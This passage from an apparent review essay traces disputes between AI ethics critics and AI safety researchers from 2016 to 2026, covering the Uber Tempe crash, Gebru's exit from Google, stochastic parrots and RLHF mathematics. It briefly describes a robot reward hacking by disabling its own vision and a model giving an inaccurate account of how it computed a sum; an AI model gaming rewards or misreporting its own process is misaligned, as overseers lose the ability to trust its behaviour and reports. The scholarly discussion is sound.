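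The complaint is stronger against the first item. Selbst and colleagues offer no test for when a tool is inappropriate, and the engineer may not be the person who decides. Pennsylvania law, for example, requires a risk assessment for sentencing. In such cases, Selbst and colleagues advise the designer to move on to the other four questions.

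## 2016–2022: First attempts to connect the critics with AI safety

In June 2016, a month after ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of unsolved problems in preventing machine learning accidents. In October, two critics wrote in *Nature* about a different gap in AI research. Over the next six years, several people tried to connect the two kinds of work. Some proposed reconciling the two sides, while others criticised AI safety on its own terms.

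### Two agendas from 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sort accidents by what went wrong in the design, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The objective is wrong. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking.
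- The objective is right, but checking it is expensive. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong. The robot may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked in a factory (distributional shift).

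They ask machine learning researchers to solve these problems by experiment. For example, a designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But a penalty on all change would also make the robot stop people from changing anything, so they suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. They list fairness, privacy and policy as related topics and leave them to others.

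Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, write that AI systems are already used in hospitals and courts, but that there are no agreed methods for assessing their lasting effects on people. Companies complied with rules, consulted future users about their values, or discussed thought experiments such as a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo find all three approaches useful, but object that companies consulting users usually assume the system will be built. They propose a "social-systems analysis" that draws on law, anthropology, STS and other disciplines and covers every stage from the first idea to regulation. They ask governments, foundations and companies to pay for it.

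A failure in Crawford and Calo's sense need not be an accident. They cite a study of software that Chicago's police used to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to the study, the police became more likely to target the people on the list, but crime did not fall. The software may well have ranked people as its designers intended.

Another of Crawford and Calo's examples is relevant to both agendas. A program that predicted complications from pneumonia recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further care. In Amodei and colleagues' scheme, the problem is unsuitable training data. Crawford and Calo would also examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that shape patient records. An engineer could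 fix this program knowing only that the training data was unsuitable, but understanding how those guidelines and policies shape the records helps predict where other programs will fail.

Neither agenda depends on superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought discussing them led to needless speculation, and Crawford and Calo thought it distracted researchers from systems already in use.

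### Proposals for peace

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018), who studies global catastrophes, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and points out that they share a moral principle. Opponents of racial bias hold that all lives count equally. Many futurists extend this to the far larger number of people not yet born, and so treat today's bias as a minor matter. Baum prefers to divide researchers into "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentist and futurist societalists could both encourage colleagues to care about social effects, look for techniques that make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover all AI.

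Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the near-term and long-term sides need each other. Policies and collaborations set up now will affect how society handles more powerful systems, and researchers who work on present harms could use the long-term side's forecasts.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the labels themselves, because they combine four separate questions:

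- Capabilities: does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects or distant ones?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher give priority to the largest effects?

The answers to the four questions can vary independently. For example, today's AI systems, which need large amounts of data, could have the long-term effect of changing what people expect of privacy for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that the two labels had led researchers to neglect such questions. The labels also caused misunderstandings, as when the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. The four questions make such disagreements clearer but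 do not settle them. Someone who prefers to work on well-understood problems will still spend a grant differently from someone who wants to prevent the largest losses.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, one group might support a public register of AI incidents to document discrimination, while the other supports it to learn how people lose control of a system. Such agreements work for measures that both groups want, but they do not help when the groups compete for money or attention.

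Baum's names and the four questions did not replace the old labels, and Stix and Maas were still using them a year after Prunkl and Whittlestone. The quarrel became more bitter with the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Researchers have since founded a joint body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it as a sign of progress, but they doubt that the two communities or their philosophies can or should merge. They recommend joint work on shared problems, much as Stix and Maas had proposed.

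### Debate experiments at OpenAI

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, sought social scientists' help with a technical problem. One way to align a system is to ask people many questions about which of two actions is better and train the system on their answers. But people answer badly when they are biased, lack expertise or have too little time to think. Irving and Askell hoped that debate would help people give better answers.

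In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, a person reads the transcript and picks a winner, and the systems learn to win. In one example about where to go on holiday, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. Irving and Askell hypothesized that true and useful arguments would be the best way to win, because a judge can follow an argument she could not have thought of herself. However, a judge who enjoys having her prejudices confirmed would reward the system that confirmed them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve the decisions of good judges and worsen those of bad ones.

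Programs in 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played the debaters as well as the judge. OpenAI advertised for full-time social scientists, and Irving and Askell met regularly with scholars at a Stanford research centre. Other groups later ran such experiments. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate over several rounds about a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer.

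These experiments used social science to test a method that AI researchers had already chosen. Irving and Askell wanted experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists, among others, but did not mention anthropology or STS. They considered only how to align a system with one person's values, because that was hard enough, and so postponed the question of who should be the judge. They cited *Gender Shades* only to show that a rule mentioning gender requires a program that can recognise gender accurately, whereas Crawford and Paglen questioned whether anyone can tell a person's gender from a picture at all. Still, experiments can show whether a clever debater can fool a judge, and critics who ask whose judgement counts also need to know this.

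### Real accidents

Deborah Raji, who had audited face analysis programs with Joy Buolamwini, and the engineer Roel Dobbe compared the 2016 list of problems with real failures. Their workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), was circulating by 2020 and covers three of the five problems.

As an example of side effects, they chose Netflix, which had released subscribers' film ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations. Researchers showed that they could identify people from the ratings, and Netflix cancelled a further contest after a lawsuit. The company's decision to publish the ratings caused the harm, not anything a program did. Amodei and colleagues had expressly left privacy to others, so this case shows that their list is narrow rather than mistaken.

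Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so Watson relied on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general for doctors to use. Raji and Dobbe also blame Watson's failure to adapt to a new drug in 2018, but the hospital had stopped working with IBM by 2017.

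### A death in Tempe, explained in two ways

Their main example for safe exploration is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

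| Seconds before impact | What happened in the car |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software changes this to an unknown object that is standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will stay in the next lane |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, and holds back the brakes for one second |
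| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms. At 3.9 seconds the car was still about 243 feet away. The car could have stopped from 45 miles per hour in about 140 feet within the software's braking limits.

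The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of its operators. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The 2016 list explains much of this. A pedestrian with a bicycle, far from a crossing, was an unusual input, and the software's changing classifications were evidence of uncertainty. Amodei and colleagues recommend that a system detect such uncertainty and either act cautiously or ask a person. They also warn that a system may act too fast for a person to check.

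Raji and Dobbe reply that Uber was testing an unfinished system and expected it to fail, so the question was why its safeguards did not work. They wrongly report that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said the safety culture led to several contributing failures. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight. The board's chairman came closer to Raji and Dobbe's view when he called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

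In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) turns this view into a method based on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. In Tempe, the car was in such a state whenever it drove at speed with unreliable software and nobody watching the road, even if the road was empty. Under this method, designers list such states and set constraints that keep the system out of them.

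Leveson also names four things that anyone or anything controlling a process needs. In Tempe, all four were deficient:

- A goal that includes safety constraints. The software did not have to slow down for an object it could not identify.
- The power to act. The software held back its brakes, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's.
- Information about the process. The operator heard no alert until the last fifth of a second, and managers seldom learned what operators were doing.
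- An accurate model of the process. The software lost track of Herzberg's path, and the operator trusted the car too much.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to retain an object's path after reclassifying it, turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Either a better program or an attentive operator might have saved Herzberg. Uber had provided neither, which system safety explains by the company's lack of an adequate procedure for assessing risks. Leveson also warns that blame gets in the way of learning from accidents. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

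Leveson's method gives engineers specific steps for dealing with organisations, which the critics' calls for attention to context often did not. But Leveson is wary of estimating risk with probabilities, and without them it is harder to decide which of many hazards to remove first. It is also harder to list what a language model must never do than to do so for a test car, because people use language models for almost anything. Dobbe called such models "unsafe by design" because nobody had managed to set reasonable safety requirements for them.

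AI safety researchers have only partly adopted the approach. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still presents the five problems of 2016 and says that ordinary software safety engineering is not enough for AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) welcomes a mention of system safety in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, but finds the field's idea of safety too technical. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also draws on Leveson, mentions "unlearned lessons" from disasters in its subtitle.

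### Systems that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise both AI safety and responsible AI for assuming that AI products work. Michigan's MIDAS program wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. Much fairness research looks for the best compromise between accuracy and equal treatment, which makes sense only if the program is accurate. If it is not, nobody has to weigh harms against benefits, and a regulator can object to the product without first deciding what is fair.

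Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face.
- Engineering failures, including missing safety features.
- Failures after release, such as unexpected inputs or attacks.
- False or exaggerated claims by the seller.

They chose only cases in which the technology had failed and somebody reported harm, so the collection shows how AI products fail but not how often.

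They are less convincing about alignment. They call fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature" and say that these fears depend on the assumption that the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective. But three of the five problems in Amodei and colleagues' list arise even when the designer has chosen the right objective, and a system can be capable enough to do serious damage without reliably doing what it was told. The leading models of 2026 carry out long and difficult tasks on their own, so critics can no longer dismiss the worry by saying that AI does not work. The third group of failures, unexpected inputs and attacks, was already a standard subject of AI safety research.

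## 2020–2026: Large language models and the break with company laboratories

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. Laboratories were competing to build ever larger models. The linguist Emily Bender thought many researchers had misunderstood what such models learn. Later that year, a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others about the risks of very large language models set off a dispute that ended Gebru's employment at Google.

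### The octopus on the cable

Bender's argument grew out of a blog post and a long Twitter dispute in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set it out in full. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

Bender and Koller call anything observable about language its form, whether marks on a page or movements of the tongue. Meaning connects form with something outside language. They define it as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend by it. Understanding means getting from e to i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning s, which is the same in every situation. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" concerns the temperature, but the speaker may intend somebody to shut the window. A language model learns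 only to predict strings of text, so its training data contain many expressions but no examples of speakers' intents or standing meanings. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn either relation, however much text it is trained on.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B had often replied to similar messages, and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus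 has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it cannot help.

Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, and one of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a task they thought no model could learn from text alone. That prediction was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, which learned only by predicting text, answered every problem in a set of two-digit additions correctly.

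The argument about meaning does not depend on the arithmetic. But Bender and Koller also try to explain why an octopus with unlimited text would still fail in practice. They say that people keep forming new intentions, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that it can only memorise, whereas a system that finds general rules does not need a stored reply for every message. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from richer data, such as text paired with photographs, or computer code with tests of what the code should do.

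### Four claims about large models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The largest had grown from 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.6 trillion in two years.

They begin with energy, citing an estimate that training one model, including an automatic search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Using the same method to raise a standard translation score by 0.1 cost about $150,000 in computing. They also ask who bears the environmental harm, noting that rising seas threaten the Maldives but nobody was building models of this size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

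The second claim is that nobody knows what is in the training data. Even a very large collection of web text can be unrepresentative of humanity. Surveys found, for example, that at most 15 per cent of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Filtering can make this worse. The makers of one widely used collection discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which would also remove pages by and for gay people. Bender and colleagues advise researchers to collect only as much text as they can document.

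Third, a model can preserve outdated social views, which Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police shootings and revised their articles on earlier ones. A model trained before then would keep the older accounts, and Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough.

The fourth claim rests on the octopus thought experiment. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" with no reference to meaning. It calls such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by probability). Readers supply the meaning because they are used to text that somebody meant, and so they may trust text for which nobody is accountable. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian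 man after software translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them". That case shows the danger of trusting fluent output, although the man did mean something and the software mistranslated it.

### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, both worked on the paper. Google first approved it for submission, then withdrew its approval. The two sides disagree about most of what else happened.

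Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both accounts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline. He wrote that it did not meet Google's standard because it left out research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru had then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone managers had consulted, and had offered to agree on a leaving date if the conditions were not met. Dean said Google accepted her resignation.

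Gebru wrote that she had told the publicity and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Managers then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract it within about a week. Her manager could only read their objections aloud to her from a confidential document. She described this in an email to an internal women's group, urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for results. Fortune (2020) reported that, according to Gebru, her managers called the email inconsistent with a manager's duties and dismissed her at once.

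A letter from Google employees supporting Gebru said that a subject expert and her manager had approved the paper in September, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?*, a post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, points out that only an employee can resign and calls the departure a mischaracterised firing. That seems right, since Gebru had offered to leave but Google chose the day. Dean's complaint about research missing from the draft may have been fair, but conference reviewers deal with such gaps all the time. The conference accepted the paper, and the published version lists Margaret Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

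Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that she had used software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. Both accounts may describe the same act. Reuters found that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", including bias in its own services, and that reviewers had demanded changes to at least three AI papers. According to Slashdot's *Google Pledges Changes To Research Oversight After Internal Revolt*, executives then promised a clearer procedure and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

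The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) reports that Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after leaving, with $3.7 million from foundations. An early project used aerial images to study how apartheid still affects land use in South Africa. The analysis suggested that in one densely populated poor area, most of the vacant land had become wealthy housing between 2011 and 2017. Gebru worried that foundations were not independent either, because technology leaders also control much of philanthropy. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) says the institute planned to earn some of its income from consulting. One outside estimate put the computing for a single GPT-3 training run at $4.6 million, more than DAIR's starting budget, so the institute could study large models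 but not build one.

### Company money in AI research

The disputes at Google concerned a handful of papers. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every sentence that presented something as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles and added other values as they found them.

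Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 89 per cent and efficiency in 84 per cent. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Only 15 per cent gave any explanation of how the work served a social need. One paper discussed possible harm and another only mentioned it. Pairs of readers agreed on 87 per cent of their decisions about sentences. Their agreement on the values in each paper was moderate, at 0.45 on a stricter measure that discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1.

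They also recorded company ties:

| Share of papers with | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author from a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| An author or funding from any company | 45% | 79% |
| An author or funding from a large technology company | 21% | 66% |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field's values help to concentrate power. They show that researchers usually praise efficiency because it allows bigger models, and that only 15 per cent of the papers that value efficiency also value low resource requirements. This is good evidence about efficiency, but for the other values the conclusion depends more on interpretation, since a small charity also wants a program that performs well. The figure for harm predates 2020, when NeurIPS began to require statements on broader impact.

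Critics make two different accusations about such ties. "Ethics washing" means that a company publishes principles and employs ethicists to look responsible or put off regulation. "Corporate capture" can occur without bad faith if researchers who depend on companies censor themselves, as boyd and Crawford had feared. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's.

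Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite a finding that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. Their own study covers 49,811 papers from ten conferences and counts only funding that the authors acknowledged. By this narrower measure, industry funded 4 per cent of papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Industry-funded papers were more likely to be highly cited, and they increasingly cited one another.

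These figures show dependence, but not that money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may fund people whose work others would have cited anyway. Google's "sensitive topics" review is more direct evidence, because reviewers asked researchers to change what they had written.

People who stayed in companies can reply that their work changed products. Gebru was at Microsoft when she co-wrote *Gender Shades*, which led Microsoft to improve its own program, and Google employees developed model cards. In 2021 researchers at Twitter tested the software that cropped users' pictures and found that it slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Twitter stopped cropping most pictures automatically. Eighteen months later, under Elon Musk, the company dismissed its machine learning ethics team. The cropping change remained, but nobody was left to look for other faults. An outside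 institute can keep looking but often lacks access to the software. The Twitter case supports the legal scholar Elettra Bietti's 2020 warning against "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing all ethical work as public relations.

### The four claims in December 2026

Bender and colleagues had good reason to worry about energy use, but they relied on a figure that was far too high. In 2021 David Patterson and others at Google and Berkeley calculated that the search behind the 284-tonne estimate had emitted only 3.2 tonnes. They also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes. Models have since become much more efficient to use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. But total demand has grown. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent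 of the world's electricity in 2024, for all purposes including AI, and expected their consumption to double by 2030.

The claim about data has held up best. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the collection filtered with the list of bad words. The filter had removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English, compared with 6 per cent of those in white American English. The LAION audits later found far worse material in undocumented image data. However, Dodge's group documented their collection after others had built it, so size does not make later documentation impossible. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has also published the full training data of its language models, and the leading companies could document theirs much better than they do.

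Value-lock has turned out to be mostly a problem of old prejudices that can survive retraining. Cost does not tie a model to the views of one year, because companies now release new models several times a year and connect them to web search. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Kalluri and others gave models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard English, without mentioning race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Their stereotypes were closest to those that American studies had recorded before the civil rights movement. Training on human ratings had made the models more polite when asked directly about Black people, but had not removed this prejudice.

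The fourth claim combines several ideas that need to be judged separately. The warning that readers would trust fluent text was right. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" has failed as a claim about what they can do. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample was found with Anthropic's model Fable, which could not have copied it because the conjecture had been open since 1939. Tao noted that anybody can check it quickly and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In May, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.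 Bender and colleagues could reply that mathematics is the manipulation of form, and they did say that models succeed at tasks of that kind. But if such tasks include research mathematics, the limit they described excludes very little, and "haphazardly" is the wrong word for how models put language together.

Researchers have also looked inside models. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to change a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal step representing Texas. When they replaced it with California, the model answered Sacramento. These findings contradict the statement in the parrots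 paper that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", although the Othello result concerns only a very simple world. The Anthropic study also gives critics some support, because when the model was asked how it had added two numbers, it described the method children learn at school but had used a different one.

None of this settles whether models mean anything by their words. Bender and Koller define meaning as requiring an intention to communicate, and a correct proof is not evidence of such an intention. Klein and colleagues later made the same kind of claim when they said that models make words but people make meaning. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued for another definition, in which much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and a model can learn these relations from text. Choosing between these definitions is a philosophical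 question. Today's models also learn from pictures, human ratings and automatically checked answers, so Bender and Koller could grant them some meaning without giving up their argument about models trained only on text.

The mathematical results do not weaken the claim that large models concentrate power. OpenAI obtained the Erdős result with a model it had not released. Companies and universities can download and adapt capable models, which spreads the benefits, but very few organisations can afford to train one of the best.

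### What the critics say now

Bender has not softened her view. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, treat "AI" as a marketing term and call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They advise readers to ask what a product automates, who benefits and how it was tested, and to ridicule inflated claims. The questions are useful whether or not a product works. Ridicule is riskier, because if a ridiculed claim comes true, people will be less willing to listen to the critic about working conditions or consent.

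The literary scholar Lauren Goodlad made a similar argument in August 2026, in University of California Press' *Putting Humanities in the Loop*. She objects that companies took most of their data without consent, rely on badly paid workers to make the models look clever, and push the models into classrooms and offices. Goodlad accepts that finding patterns in carefully chosen data can help with specific tasks, such as climate research or radiology. But her distinction between useful specialised tools and overrated chatbots no longer fits the evidence well, because Fable is a general-purpose language model.

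Some humanities scholars think their colleagues have underrated the technology. Soon after the stochastic parrots paper, Ted Underwood argued that a language model makes more sense as a model of culture than as a failed individual mind, and that humanists should want to study it for that reason. In *Language Machines* (2025), the literary scholar Leif Weatherby criticises what he calls "remainder humanism", which defines the human as whatever machines cannot yet do, a definition that narrows with every new model. He thinks language models do produce language, and that literary theory can help explain how. This gives humanists a subject they can keep studying as models improve. It is also compatible with the complaints about labour, data and power, since those do not depend on the models performing badly.

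## 2022–2026: Whose values alignment training uses

A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, since questions often come in lists on the web. Companies turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The judgements form preference data, records of which of two answers a person or another model judged better. Critics who had asked who labelled the pictures in ImageNet now asked whose preferences shaped the assistants, and whether a preference is the same as a value.

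### How preference training works

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe three steps:

1. Engineers train the model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. From many such choices, engineers train a second program, the reward model, to give any answer a score, called its reward.
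3. Engineers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had after the first step.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is:

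P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A, setting the probability to 0.7 gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two rewards.

In the third step, engineers maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give each of its answers than the starting model was. If training reaches the best possible result, the odds that the model gives A and not B are:

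new odds = starting odds × e^([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

The table applies this to the 70:30 example.

| Penalty weight β | Starting model gives A | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 37% |

Without a penalty, the model would also give the majority's answer every time when the majority is only 51 per cent. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse", and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that it most harms groups with little presence in the preference data. A penalty weight of 1 reproduces the annotators' split only if the starting model was neutral. If the starting model gave A only 20 per cent of the time, the trained model still gives the less popular answer most of the time, even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Engineers often stop training early, which preserves some variety but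 does not remove the bias.

Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory gives 70:30 whichever answer the starting model favoured. By their own measure, this brought the answers of two small language models 29 and 41 per cent closer to the reward model's preferences. Whether 70:30 is right depends on the question. If 30 per cent of annotators believe that vaccines cause autism, a model should not repeat that claim to 30 per cent of its users. Even on a matter of taste, someone who asks once still sees only one answer.

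With three or more answers, a reward model also works as a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to either alternative, so A scores 60 per cent. But B scores 70 per cent, the average of 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so B gets the highest reward.

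Nobody ranks B last, and many people would defend choosing it as a compromise. But A would have won if the model had never written C. Halpern and colleagues warn that the result can also change when a model writes several near-copies of one answer, which language models often do. The Borda count was a by-product of a convenient formula, and engineers had been using it for years before anyone in the field discussed it as a way to settle disagreements between people.

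### Are preferences values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, who are AI researchers themselves, argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the problem begins before anyone combines people's preferences. They call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist". It assumes that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, that a rational machine should do the same, and that a machine is aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

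Their main objection is that "preference" is a thin concept. A preference shows that somebody ranked one option above another, but not why. Helpfulness and honesty are thick concepts, because applying them requires describing a situation as well as approving of it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz drew a similar distinction between a thin description of a closing eyelid, which covers only the movement, and a thick description, which includes the context that shows whether it is a twitch, a wink or a parody of somebody else's wink. Without the reasons behind a choice, a reward model's prediction of how the annotator would choose in a new situation is a guess.

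People also cannot always rank their options. Someone choosing between living in a democracy where they risk poverty and living securely without political freedom may find neither option better, but a reward model still assigns each a score. Preferences also change, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little.

Counting everyone's preferences equally can also measure the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. If most said yes, that would be good evidence about enjoyment but not about whether a company should offer the model. Similarly, if most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic trope, the reward model will not penalise it. In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, or choosing annotators from the people most exposed to the harm.

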